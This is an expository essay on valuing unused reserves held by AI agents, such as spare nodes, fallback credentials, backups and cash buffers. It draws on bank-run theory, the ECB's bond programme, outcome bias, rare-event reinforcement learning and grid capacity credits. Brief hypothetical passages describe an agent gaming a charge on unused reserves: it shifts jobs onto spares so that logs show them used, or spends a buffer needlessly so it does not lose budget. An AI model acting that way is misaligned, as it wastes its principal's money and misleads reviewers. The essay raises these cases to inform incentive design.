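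Access on demand can also depend on a person. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, a request that the agent's budget can't cover goes to the owner, and in their example it lapses after 30 minutes without an answer. Even when the owner answers, approval may be a weak safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a March 2026 Anthropic engineering post reporting that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Some of those approvals were probably careless, but the figure doesn't show how many, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

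A credential issued before its provider goes down may still work during the outage. If the system receiving the credential can verify it without contacting the provider, the agent can still log in, but the provider can't quickly cancel a stolen credential. Checking with the provider at every use allows quick cancellation, but then an outage locks the agent out. Parkinson and colleagues rely on such online checks to withdraw access early. They do not consider what happens when the provider is down, and they exclude a compromised identity provider from their analysis.

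As a compromise, an agent can request the fallback shortly before it is most likely to need it. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. If the agent in the example held the fallback only for the last hour before the deadline, the exposure would cost about 42 cents instead of $10. The fallback would cover an outage that began during that hour if the receiving system could verify it without the provider. If an outage had already begun, the request would fail, but the agent would have an hour to warn its principal.

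For more serious losses, the principal can keep an independent emergency credential and give it to the agent only when needed. Until then, the agent can't misuse the credential or reveal it to an attacker. The fallback works only if the agent can reach the principal in time, so the principal should include that step when testing it.

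## Why non-use understates what a reserve contributed

When an agent finishes a job without drawing on its reserve, the principal has a bill and no visible benefit. In the running example, the spare node leaves the principal $40 worse off in the 95% of jobs without a failure and $1,960 better off in the other 5%. The average is the familiar $60:

0.95 × (−$40) + 0.05 × $1,960 = $60.

A reviewer who scores only the jobs without a failure will record a $40 loss on every one, however many jobs are scored. In 1,000 jobs, about 950 would lose $40 each, or $38,000 in total, while the other 50 would gain a combined $98,000. Leaving out those 50 makes a policy that gained the principal $60,000 look like one that lost $38,000.

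### What the unused cases leave out

Let p be the probability of the contingency, L the loss that the reserve prevents, and h the holding cost. The reserve's net value is L − h if the contingency occurs, −h if it doesn't, and pL − h on average. The result for an uneventful job contains neither p nor L, so it depends only on what the reserve cost. Here are four spares that each cost $40:

| Spare | Result if no node fails | Result if a node fails | Average |
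|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing $2,000 | −$40 | $1,960 | $60 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $200,000 | −$40 | $199,960 | $160 |
| 1% chance of losing $2,000 | −$40 | $1,960 | −$20 |
| 5% chance of losing $2,000, but the spare is broken | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |

The agent should rent the spare in the top two rows and not in the bottom two, but all four get the same score if the job is uneventful. For a working spare, that score is lower than the true average by pL, the expected loss avoided, because the reviewer has counted the reserve's full cost and none of its benefit.

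Scoring only the jobs in which a node failed instead overstates what a reserve contributed. The spare in the third row then appears to gain $1,960, although renting it loses the principal $20 on average. One job saved by a reserve therefore doesn't show that the reserve was a hedge.

Reviewers can make this selection without meaning to. An audit that lists everything an agent held and never used contains only cases where the reserve brought no visible benefit. To judge the policy, the reviewer has to include jobs where the agent used the same kind of reserve, or estimate p and L from other evidence.

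### Insurance that prevents the event it covers

So far, we have assumed that an unused spare has no effect except its cost. But some reserves also change what other people do, and these can be worth their cost even if no one draws on them.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank whose depositors can cause the failure they fear. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people deposit $100 each and the bank invests it all. Every $100 grows to $200 after two years, but the bank gets back only $100 if it ends the investment after one. Twenty depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $125 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides whatever remains among the others a year later.

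If only those 20 withdraw early, the bank pays out $2,500. The remaining $7,500 doubles, and the other 80 depositors receive $187.50 each, so anyone who can wait should. But if everyone tries to withdraw after one year, the bank can pay only 80 of them, and anyone who waits gets nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if the bank's investments are sound. The run leaves the depositors with $10,000 between them instead of $17,500.

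Now suppose the government guarantees that every depositor will receive what the bank promised, and will raise taxes if necessary. Depositors who can wait to withdraw their money then have no reason to run, so the government pays nothing. The guarantee would appear unused in its accounts, but cancelling it would expose the depositors to a possible $7,500 loss.

Diamond and Dybvig show that a deposit guarantee can stay completely unused when the bank knows how many people will need their money early. If that number is unpredictable, their scheme does collect some taxes. Depositors also have to believe that the insurer can pay. A government can rely on its power to tax, but a private insurer has to hold reserves. Those reserves might prevent a run every year without ever being spent.

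The guarantee's value still depends on the next-best remedy. The bank in this example could instead announce that it will stop paying after a fixed number of early withdrawals. Any limit from 20 to 59 depositors would leave those who wait with more than $125, so nobody would gain by running, the bank would never have to enforce the limit, and insurance would add nothing. Insurance has an advantage when the number of early withdrawals is uncertain, because a limit might then turn away people who need their money.

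Protection that works this well can make the danger seem imaginary. In a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog, published by Washington University's business school, Dybvig recalled that when he presented the paper at Wharton, someone in the audience objected that there were no bank runs any more and asked why anyone should care. But the paper credits institutions set up since the Great Depression with preventing runs in the United States, and it mentions two aborted runs in 1982 alone. The lack of runs while those institutions were in place didn't show what would happen without them.

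### A bond-buying programme that bought no bonds

A bond-buying programme that the European Central Bank (ECB) announced in 2012 had measurable effects without being used. At the time, investors were demanding high interest rates to lend to Italy and Spain. On 26 July, the bank's president, Mario Draghi, said that within its mandate it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 2 August he announced that the ECB might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank set out the terms of the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). It set no advance limit on the amount, would concentrate on bonds with up to three years left to run, and would attach conditions. Almost two years later, no country had asked the bank to activate the programme.

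Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how bond yields, the returns that investors demand, changed on the day of each announcement and the day after. Two-year yields fell by a total of 1.99 percentage points in Italy and 2.34 in Spain. After adjusting for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news, they put the falls at 1.75 and 2.09 points. Ten-year yields fell only about half as much or less, which fits the programme's focus on shorter bonds. German and French two-year yields hardly moved.

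The size of the effect depends on how many days one counts. With the same adjustment, Spain's two-year yield fell by 0.77 percentage points on the announcement days alone and by 2.96 points over three-day periods. The adjustment covers only published releases, so political news on the same days could also have influenced the result. However, the falls did not reverse within five days, and Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016) kept the estimate of about two points in the journal version.

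The effect on the wider economy is much less certain. Altavilla and colleagues assumed that the lower two-year yields would last for three years and used a statistical model to compare the economy with and without the announcements. They estimated that the announcements would raise output after three years by 1.5% in Italy and 2.0% in Spain, with about an 80% chance that each effect was positive. These estimates depend on a scenario without the announcements that nobody could observe, and two of the three researchers worked at the ECB.

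Other estimates are larger but cover more than OMT. NBER's *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis* reports falls of four percentage points in Italian and Spanish two-year yields. It summarises *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017), which also covers an earlier programme under which the ECB did buy bonds. The 2017 paper attributes 37% of the average fall in yields to a lower risk of default, 13% to a lower risk that a country would leave the euro and repay in another currency, and the remaining half to reduced market segmentation, meaning fewer barriers to investors trading freely across bond markets. These shares combine both programmes, so we can't tell from them how a promise alone worked.

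The immediate effect of OMT seems to have been a fall of roughly two percentage points in two-year yields. The ECB bought no bonds under the programme, so measuring its contribution by purchases would have given zero.

Deposit insurance and OMT worked because other people knew about them. A spare node that only the agent knows about can't reassure anyone, but an agent's reserve can affect a negotiation if the other side knows about it. Suppose a courier will charge $90 if it thinks the agent has no alternative. For $5, the agent can hold a booking with a second courier at $70. If the first courier learns of the booking and cuts its price to $65, the agent accepts and cancels the backup. The principal has paid $70 and saved $20, although the $5 fee would look wasted in a log. If the first courier never hears of the booking and still asks for $90, the agent uses the backup and the principal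 pays $75, which is $5 more than when the booking went unused.

### A fallback that permits a better plan

A reserve can also change what the agent itself does. Suppose an agent can process its principal's data by a slow, safe method that earns $300. A faster method earns $400 but has a 10% chance of corrupting the data, which would leave the principal with a loss of $1,500. Without a backup copy, the faster method is worth

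0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $1,500 = $210,

so the agent should choose the safe one. A backup copy costs $20 and reduces the loss from corruption to $200. The faster method is now worth

0.9 × $400 − 0.1 × $200 − $20 = $320,

so the agent should make the copy and use the faster method. The principal gains $20 on average.

In nine jobs out of ten, the agent never touches the backup and the principal receives $380, which is $80 more than the safe method would have earned. In the tenth, the agent restores the data and the principal loses $220, which is $520 worse than the safe method. All of the benefit comes from jobs in which the backup goes unused. A reviewer who scores an unused backup at −$20 understates its contribution by $100, because the principal earned $80 more than the safe method would have.

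The backup is also easy to overvalue. Before its $20 cost, it adds $40, the difference between $340 from the faster method and $300 from the safe one. Valuing it at $130, because it prevents a 10% chance of losing an extra $1,300, is wrong because an agent without a backup would have used the safe method and never faced that risk. The reviewer therefore needs to know which plan the agent would have followed without the reserve. The agent should record that plan before it starts, since an explanation written afterwards could justify almost any reserve.

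Deposit insurance has the same effect on a bank's plans. Without insurance or a limit on withdrawals, the bank in the earlier example could promise only $100 to people who withdraw early if it wanted to be safe from runs. They could get that by investing on their own, so the bank would offer them nothing extra. Insurance lets it promise $125 and still keep most of its money in long-term investments.

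The same freedom can encourage too much risk. Diamond and Dybvig note that insurance may influence which investments a bank's managers choose if outsiders can't fully observe those investments, and they expect insurance to require some regulation. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) describes a similar problem with levees. People build more behind a levee, so a flood that gets past it can do more damage than before. If the faster method in the example also exposed customers to an expected loss of $50 that the backup couldn't prevent, the $20 gain would become a net loss of $30. A log of whether the agent used the backup wouldn't show that loss either.

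### How people judge protection that went unused

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found it in five experiments with students. In one, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they rated a doctor's decision to perform heart surgery with an 8% risk of death 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

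An experiment on gambles is closer to the case of an unused reserve. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students also learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 on average if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won. A principal who rents a spare also gives up a likely better result to avoid a possible worse one. Learning that no node failed is like learning that the man would have won, and it may make a sound choice look worse.

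The bias also affected whom people trusted. In another experiment, students could let a classmate choose between decks of cards on their behalf. When the classmate tried a deck of unknown composition, won, then switched to an ordinary deck and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet switching made more sense after a loss, since a losing card suggested the unknown deck was poor. A reviewer could similarly take authority away from an agent that was merely unlucky.

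Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't remove the bias. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated successful decisions higher. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery part of that experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Average ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, though that figure is less precise because there were few such people.

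None of these experiments asked people to judge an unused reserve. Flood insurance provides evidence from real purchases, but it is harder to interpret. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues examined policies in the US government's flood insurance programme from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two, and 20% after eight. Half of new policies typically lapsed within two to four years. American households stayed in one home for a median of five to six years, so moving probably explains only some of the lapses.

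Howard Kunreuther, one of the 2012 study's researchers, has said that many owners cancel after several years without a claim, as Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported. The study doesn't establish that they cancel because they have paid for years and received nothing. Owners who made a claim in their first year kept their policies no longer, on average, than those who didn't. Those with small claims kept them longer, perhaps because an early payment made the insurance seem worthwhile, while those with very large claims dropped them sooner, perhaps because the flood had forced them to move. The data also don't show whether an owner whose policy ended had cancelled the insurance, moved house or changed insurer.

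Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports that close to 30% of single-family policies in 2012 had been in place for more than six years. That figure is consistent with new policies being short-lived, because a snapshot of current policies includes long-lasting ones from many earlier years and misses those that have lapsed.

The number of flood insurance policies rose by 14.3% in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, compared with 4% or less in the other years studied. The new buyers kept their policies no longer than earlier buyers had. This suggests that a recent flood makes insurance more attractive and that the effect fades, but some households may have dropped their policies because they needed the money for something else.

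### When a quiet record is real evidence

Ignoring non-use altogether would also be a mistake. If an agent runs job after job and no node fails, failures may be rarer than it thought. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Someone who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the proportion of red cards, but they would learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing the card each time, because they already know that half the cards are red.

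An agent's knowledge of failure rates usually lies between these extremes. Bayesian statistics represents what the agent believes before the jobs begin as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has an average of a / (a + b). Roughly speaking, it represents the knowledge an agent would have after seeing a failures and b jobs without one. After n more jobs without a failure, the estimated rate becomes

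a / (a + b + n).

Suppose the agent starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior, the equivalent of one failure in 20 jobs. It estimates a 5% failure rate, but on little evidence. After 30 jobs without a failure, the estimate falls to 1/50, or 2%, which is the break-even rate for a $40 spare. One more job without a failure would bring it below 2%, and the agent should then stop renting the spare.

Now suppose the agent starts with Beta(50, 950), the equivalent of 50 failures in 1,000 jobs. The estimate is again 5%, but after 30 jobs without a failure it is still 4.9%, and the next spare is worth about $57 after its cost. The estimate reaches 2% only after 1,500 jobs without a failure, since 50 / 2,500 is 2%. Whether a month without failures justifies giving up a spare can therefore depend on how much evidence the agent started with.

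A prior this strong is justified only if the earlier 1,000 jobs resemble the new ones. Under Beta(50, 950), the chance of no failure in the next 100 jobs is less than 1%. An agent that saw no failures in those 100 jobs should question the prior then, without waiting for the other 1,400, and check whether the machines had changed or some failures had gone unrecorded.

A lower estimate should change the agent's next decision, but it also doesn't mean that the earlier spares were a mistake. The agent with the weak prior spent $1,200 on 30 spares and used none. Just before the thirtieth job, its estimated failure rate was still 1 / 49, so the spare would prevent an expected loss of about $40.82. Given what the agent knew when it bought them, each of the 30 spares was worth its $40 price.

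The number of uneventful jobs needed to justify dropping a spare also depends on the size of the loss. A $40 spare that protects against a $200,000 loss breaks even at a failure rate of 0.02% per job. If the agent starts with a Beta(1, 999) prior, an estimate of 0.1% based on very little evidence, it would need 4,000 uneventful jobs to bring the estimate down to 0.02%. Thirty would lower it only to about 0.097%.

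This reasoning applies only to jobs in which no node failed. If a node failed but the spare went unused, because a checkpoint was enough or the spare was broken, the failure should still raise the estimated failure rate. Counting such a job as failure-free would make failures seem rarer than they are.

Non-use also understates a reserve's contribution when the reserve prevents the event it was held for. Years without bank runs may show that deposit insurance works, that runs would have been rare anyway, or both. To tell which, a reviewer would have to compare similar banks with and without insurance, or look for other evidence such as the aborted runs of 1982. A government that treated the years without runs as evidence against the insurance could cancel it and cause the next run.

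One uneventful job should only slightly lower the estimated value of an ordinary spare node. The expected loss that the next spare would avoid falls from $100 to about $95 with the weak prior, and to $99.90 with the strong prior. A reviewer who scores the spare at −$40 has in effect lowered that figure by the full $100, which is about 20 times too much with the weak prior and 1,000 times too much with the strong one.

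## Learning and measuring a reserve's worth

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results with a number called a reward, and adjusting the system to make actions followed by higher rewards more likely. Nobody tells the system which action was right, so it can learn what a reserve is worth only from the rewards it receives after holding one or going without.

When a job goes smoothly, an agent learns only what it gave up by holding a reserve, so nearly all the evidence for holding one comes from a few failures. The agent may have to run many jobs before it has seen enough failures to judge what the reserve is worth.

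### How many jobs it takes

In the running example, the spare gains the principal $1,960 in 5% of jobs and loses $40 in the rest. The average gain is $60, but individual results vary around it with a standard deviation of $436. The average of n jobs has a standard error of $436 / √n, which is roughly how far it is likely to be from the true figure. Statisticians often ask for an effect of at least two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. The average gain exceeds that threshold once

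n > (2 × $436 / $60)² ≈ 210 jobs.

Even after 210 jobs, the agent's measured average gain is about as likely to fall below $60 as above it, so the agent has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. It needs about 840 jobs to be nearly certain of passing.

Now suppose the risk is a 0.1% chance of losing $100,000. The spare still avoids an expected loss of $100 and gains $60 on average, but the agent needs about 11,000 jobs to detect that gain. Half of all agents would see no failure in their first 690 or so jobs.

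Both figures assume that the agent knows what each failure would have cost without the spare. If it had to find out by working without one, the principal would expect to lose $21,000 to failures over 210 jobs, compared with $8,400 for renting a spare every time.

Other differences between jobs make the comparison harder still. Suppose results also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $1,000. An agent that compares equal numbers of jobs with and without a spare then needs about 2,430 of each.

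Many learning systems change their estimates on less evidence than that. Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate of the gain from holding a spare, and moves it a tenth of the way towards the result of each new job. Even if the estimate starts at the correct figure of $60, nine uneventful jobs in a row will push it below zero, and there is a 63% chance that the first nine jobs are uneventful. If the agent moves the estimate by only a hundredth of the way each time, pushing it below zero would take 92 uneventful jobs in a row, and the chance that the first 92 are all uneventful is less than 1%. But that agent would be slow to notice if the machines had become more reliable.

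In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), Frank, Mannor and Precup studied learning when rare events occur regardless of what the agent does. They warn that standard algorithms are likely to learn slowly if such events occur only at their natural rate during training.

An agent can learn more from the same experience by learning about the steps that lead to a failure. Suppose nodes fail only after overheating, which happens in 10% of these jobs. If the agent has seen hundreds of nodes overheat in other kinds of jobs, and half of them failed, it can estimate a 5% chance of failure in these jobs. Temporal-difference learning works this way, updating the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next instead of waiting for the final result. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, in systems with a finite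 number of states, one version can estimate small probabilities far more efficiently than averaging final results. The agent still has to see some nodes fail after overheating.

### Learning to save by trial and error

A cash buffer is harder to learn about than a spare node, because the effects of saving a dollar today may not appear for years. *Individual Learning About Consumption* (Allen and Carroll, 2001) tested whether consumers could find a good buffer-stock policy, one that aims for a target level of wealth, by trying different policies and keeping the best.

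Their simulated consumers can't borrow and earn no interest. Each year's income is 70%, 100% or 130% of the average, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The exact best policy has no simple formula, but a rule with two numbers comes very close to it. One is the target for money on hand, and the other is how strongly the consumer adjusts spending when above or below that target. A consumer using the exact policy would pay only 0.3% of a year's average income to avoid switching to the best two-number rule, but 57% to avoid switching to spending everything they have each year.

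The simple rule is easy to state but very hard to learn from experience. Allen and Carroll gave 1,000 simulated consumers 400 versions of it, of which 20 were good, costing less than 5% of a year's income compared with the exact policy. Each consumer tried every version several times, for a number of years from the same starting point, and chose the one with the best average result. With ten trials of 20 years each, the search took 80,000 years, and between 34% and 58% of consumers chose a good version, depending on their initial savings. Only the longest search, 4 million years, raised the success rate above 80% for every level of initial savings. Even a consumer who could narrow the choice to four versions would need at least 10,000 years.

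The consumers had difficulty because a good rule tried when incomes happen to be low can easily look worse than a poor rule tried when they happen to be high. An agent that compared buffers of $40, $60 and $80 by how its tasks turned out would face the same difficulty, though it could run tasks much faster than a household lives through years.

In *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll*, Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues (2014) questioned this pessimistic conclusion. In their simulations, consumers who only adjusted to their own results or imitated one another did poorly. Those who formed expectations from a mental model that they revised over time did much better. This suggests that an agent should learn how often contingencies occur and how large the resulting losses are, then calculate a reserve from those figures, instead of trying out different reserves and comparing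 the total results.

### Rare events that people learn about from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students made a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice for real money. In each group, 25 students faced each of the six problems.

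One of the problems closely resembles an insurance decision. The students could accept a certain loss of three points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% chose it, compared with only 28% of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average differed by 36 percentage points between the groups, and five of the six differences were statistically significant.

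Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times in total, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent results also had more influence, since the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%.

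Researchers disagree about whether unlucky samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that they do, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond what sampling error explains. If sampling error is the only problem, showing a longer record to the principal who reviews an agent's spares should correct it. If people also discount rare failures they have seen, the principal would do better to work from a calculation.

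### Charging for reserves that go unused

A developer who worries about hoarding might charge an agent for every reserve it holds and doesn't use. Suppose the charge is c dollars, subtracted from the agent's score. In the running example the spare goes unused in 95% of jobs, so renting it is now worth

$60 − 0.95 × c

to the agent. This falls below zero once c exceeds about $63. The agent then stops renting the spare and its principal loses $60 per job on average.

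The agent may find a reason to use the spare instead of giving it up. Suppose it can move a healthy job onto the spare at a cost of $15 in delay. It will do so whenever the charge is higher than $15, even if the charge is also higher than $63. The principal then pays for an average of $14.25 in pointless delay per job. Because the log lists every rented spare as used, a reviewer who counted unused resources would see a large improvement.

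A charge that is too small to change the best decision can still make that decision harder to learn. At a charge of $50, renting the spare is still worthwhile, but the average gain is only $12.50. A learning agent would need about 5,100 jobs to detect a gain that small, compared with 210 without the charge. In 19 jobs out of 20, it would pay the charge and see no benefit.

The charge also makes the agent drop hedges that are worth holding by only a small margin. With a $20 charge, the spare in the running example would still be well worth holding. But if the chance of failure were 2.5%, the spare would gain the principal only $10, less than the charge, and the agent would drop it.

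Some charge may still be justified if the agent doesn't bear the full cost of what it holds, as with the earlier agent whose score reflected only a fifth of the rent. The developer should then charge the missing $32 whenever the agent holds a spare, whether or not it uses it. That gives the agent no reason to use a spare needlessly, and it will still decline a second spare that avoids an expected loss of $9.

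### Budgets that expire

Governments have much experience with penalties for leaving resources unused, because many public budgets expire at the end of the year. An agency that keeps money back for an emergency loses it if no emergency comes, so in the final weeks it has a reason to spend the money on almost anything.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week during the rest of it. Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings. Unlike most agencies, the Department of Justice may carry some unused money forward, and its technology spending showed no comparable surge.

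The lower ratings suggest that the deadline led to worse purchases. The surge in spending is weaker evidence of waste, because an agency might have good reasons to buy late in the year.

Eichenauer (2020), in *December Fever in Public Finance*, found a similar pattern in daily records of 27 OECD countries' voluntary contributions to the World Bank between 2002 and 2013. Contributions rose sharply at the end of a country's budget year, though less so in countries with better administration. Unexpected demands for money earlier in the year reduced the surge. This fits the idea that governments had held part of the year-end money as a reserve, since those that had already used it had less left to spend before the deadline.

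An agent's cash buffer could expire in the same way. Suppose the agent with $60 set aside for a courier's price rise knows that if it returns the money, it will get $60 less next time. It might buy a faster delivery that is worth only $10 to the principal, who would lose $50 without seeing an unused balance. If the agent could keep the $60 for its next delivery, it would have no reason to do this. But the principal should limit how much the agent carries forward, because an agent that kept every unspent buffer would soon hold far more than any courier could charge.

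### Forcing the failure

To measure what a reserve contributes without waiting for a rare failure, a tester can simulate the job and cause the failure deliberately. The tester runs the simulation twice, once with the reserve and once without, keeping everything else the same, including the data, prices and random events. The differences between jobs that made the earlier comparison so slow then cancel out.

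In the run without the reserve, the agent must still be free to reload a checkpoint or choose a safer plan, as it would in real life. The tester should also run some pairs with no failure, to measure the holding cost and any effect the reserve has on an uneventful job. Finally, the tester weights the two results by the probability of failure, p, which comes from separate evidence:

net value = p × (average gain with a failure) + (1 − p) × (average gain without one).

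Suppose the spare works in 90% of forced failures, gaining an average of $1,760 when a node fails and losing $40 when none does. With a 5% failure rate, the formula gives $50, the same as the earlier calculation for a spare with this readiness. If p is known, 20 pairs of runs with a forced failure estimate this figure with a standard error of about $7. Observing ordinary jobs instead would take about 3,800 of them to reach the same precision.

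The tester has to estimate p, which is often the least certain part of the calculation. If the tester has records of 1,000 similar jobs with 50 failures, the uncertainty in p adds a standard error of about $12, more than the simulation does. So forcing failures doesn't remove the need for many observations when the contingency is very rare. For the 0.1% risk of losing $100,000, someone still has to observe about 11,000 jobs to be reasonably sure that failures are common enough to justify the rent.

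But those observations are much easier to collect. The tester can learn how often nodes fail from the records of any comparable machines, including those whose owners never held a spare, so nobody has to lose $100,000 to find out what a spare would have saved.

### Importance sampling

Forcing one failure at a fixed moment works when the tester knows which failure matters. In a longer job with many random events, the tester may not know which combinations cause trouble. Importance sampling handles this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then giving each of them less weight in the average.

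Let f(X) be the result of a run in which the random events are X. Write p(X) for the real probability of those events and q(X) for their probability in the simulation. Then

average of f(X) under p = average of f(X) × p(X) / q(X) under q.

This holds because an event that the simulation makes ten times too common counts a tenth as much. The simulation must give every event that affects the result some chance of occurring.

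Suppose the tester raises the failure rate in the running example from 5% to 50%. Each run with a failure gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1, and each run without one gets 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. The weighted average is

0.5 × 0.1 × $1,960 + 0.5 × 1.9 × (−$40) = $60,

the same as before. Because the weighted results vary much less, the average gain exceeds two standard errors after about 21 runs. The saving is much larger for rarer events:

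| Risk covered by a $40 spare | Jobs needed at the real failure rate | Runs needed at a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing $2,000 | 210 | 21 |
| 1% chance of losing $10,000 | 1,100 | 22 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $100,000 | 11,000 | 22 |

These figures again assume that the tester knows the real failure rate, since the weights depend on it.

Physicists use similar methods to study unlikely behaviour in physical systems. Rose (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, aims to "make rare events typical" by using reinforcement learning to find a simulation that produces them on demand. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) applies the idea to safety testing, changing the probabilities in the environment so that a simulation reaches dangerous states often enough to measure.

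Long jobs cause trouble because the weights multiply at every step. Suppose a job runs for 100 hours with a 0.05% chance of failure each hour, so that about 95% of jobs finish without a failure. If the tester raises the hourly chance to 5%, only 0.6% of simulated runs finish without a failure, and each of those has a weight of about 160. More than half the time, a batch of 100 simulated runs will include no failure-free runs, even though most real jobs are failure-free.

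*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms for long sequences like this. The algorithms change the simulated probabilities according to the current state, for example by making a failure more likely only when it would do the most damage. They also combine several altered simulations, because a system can fail in unrelated ways and a single simulation may concentrate on one and miss the others. On a simulated control task, the algorithms were more accurate than several existing methods.

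An agent can also use importance sampling to learn when to hold a reserve. Frank and colleagues assume a simulator in which they can change the probability of the rare event, and prove that their algorithms still converge. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to edge computing, in which small servers close to users run time-sensitive work for devices such as cars. The system decides where to run a user's service and whether to keep a backup copy on another server as the user moves. A backup takes resources to store and move, and it doesn't help if the server holding it fails.

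In Siew and colleagues' simulator, failures occur in proportion to how much they contribute to total cost, and weights correct for the difference from the real failure rate. The trained system then runs in ordinary conditions, where failures are rare. Siew and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm converges to the best policy for the real failure rate. In simulations based on recorded data, the system reduced the cost of failures compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training in a simulator also spares users the failures the system needs to learn from.

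Without the weights, an agent that trained with a 50% failure rate would learn that a spare avoids an expected loss of $1,000, and it would pay almost any rent for one.

### How electricity planners credit standby plant

Electricity planners have long had to value power stations that may hardly ever run. They estimate how much a station reduces the risk of a shortage.

PJM operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Its reliability standard is an expected shortage on no more than one day in ten years (PJM, 2021, planning manual). Planners model uncertainty in both demand and power station performance, and calculate the probability of a shortage in each hour. Rocha Garrido (2020) explains in *Effective Load Carrying Capability (ELCC)* how PJM keeps the set of stations fixed and varies demand in the model until the expected number of days with a shortage is exactly 0.1 a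 year.

Planners can then add a new station and see how much further demand can rise before the risk returns to the same level. This increase is the station's effective load-carrying capability. If a new 100-megawatt standby station allows demand to rise by 80 megawatts, planners credit it with 80 megawatts, even if it then sits idle all year.

Planners can also calculate the credit by finding how much imaginary "perfect capacity", which never breaks down, could replace the station. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *ELCC Explained*, 30 megawatts of perfect capacity could replace a 100-megawatt solar plant, so the plant's credit is 30%. Planners find the figure by running many simulations with different demand and weather.

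The same approach works for a pool of spare nodes. Suppose each job has an independent 5% chance of needing a replacement node, and the owner accepts a 1% chance that the pool runs out. The pool can support three jobs at a time with one spare and nine with two. The second spare therefore gets credit for six jobs, even though when nine jobs are running there is a 93% chance that none of them will need it.

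This method also accounts for failures with a common cause. In a fact sheet, PJM gives correlated outages as a reason for changing how it measures capacity. If a cold spell freezes the gas supply to a new standby station and several existing ones at once, the new station will do little to prevent a shortage, so its credit will be low however reliable it is on other days.

A station's credit depends on what else is on the grid, so it can change even if the station doesn't. PJM calculates the combined contribution of all the stations in its analysis, then uses a rule of thumb to divide the total among different types. *Resource Adequacy*, from the electricity research institute EPRI, distinguishes full probabilistic methods from simpler approximations, some of which look only at selected periods. It also notes growing interest in separate credits for each season, because a resource may contribute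 much more in one season than in another. An agent's spare could similarly be worth more in a busy month, when replacements are hard to find.

The credit measures how much a reserve contributes, but not whether it is worth the money. The pool's owner still has to compare the cost of the second spare with the value of running six more jobs. The 1% limit also matters a great deal, because the same two spares would support fewer jobs under a stricter limit.

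### Where these measurements can go wrong

A simulation can't reveal a weakness that its designers left out. If they assume that a spare takes over instantly, it will do so in every run, and testers will learn nothing about slow handovers or missing software. Siew and colleagues assume that failures don't depend on what the system does, which is reasonable for a hardware fault but not for a server that fails because the system overloaded it. One remedy is to switch off a real node during a low-stakes job and compare the result with the simulation, much as Ma compared tests of nuclear plants' generators with real losses of power.

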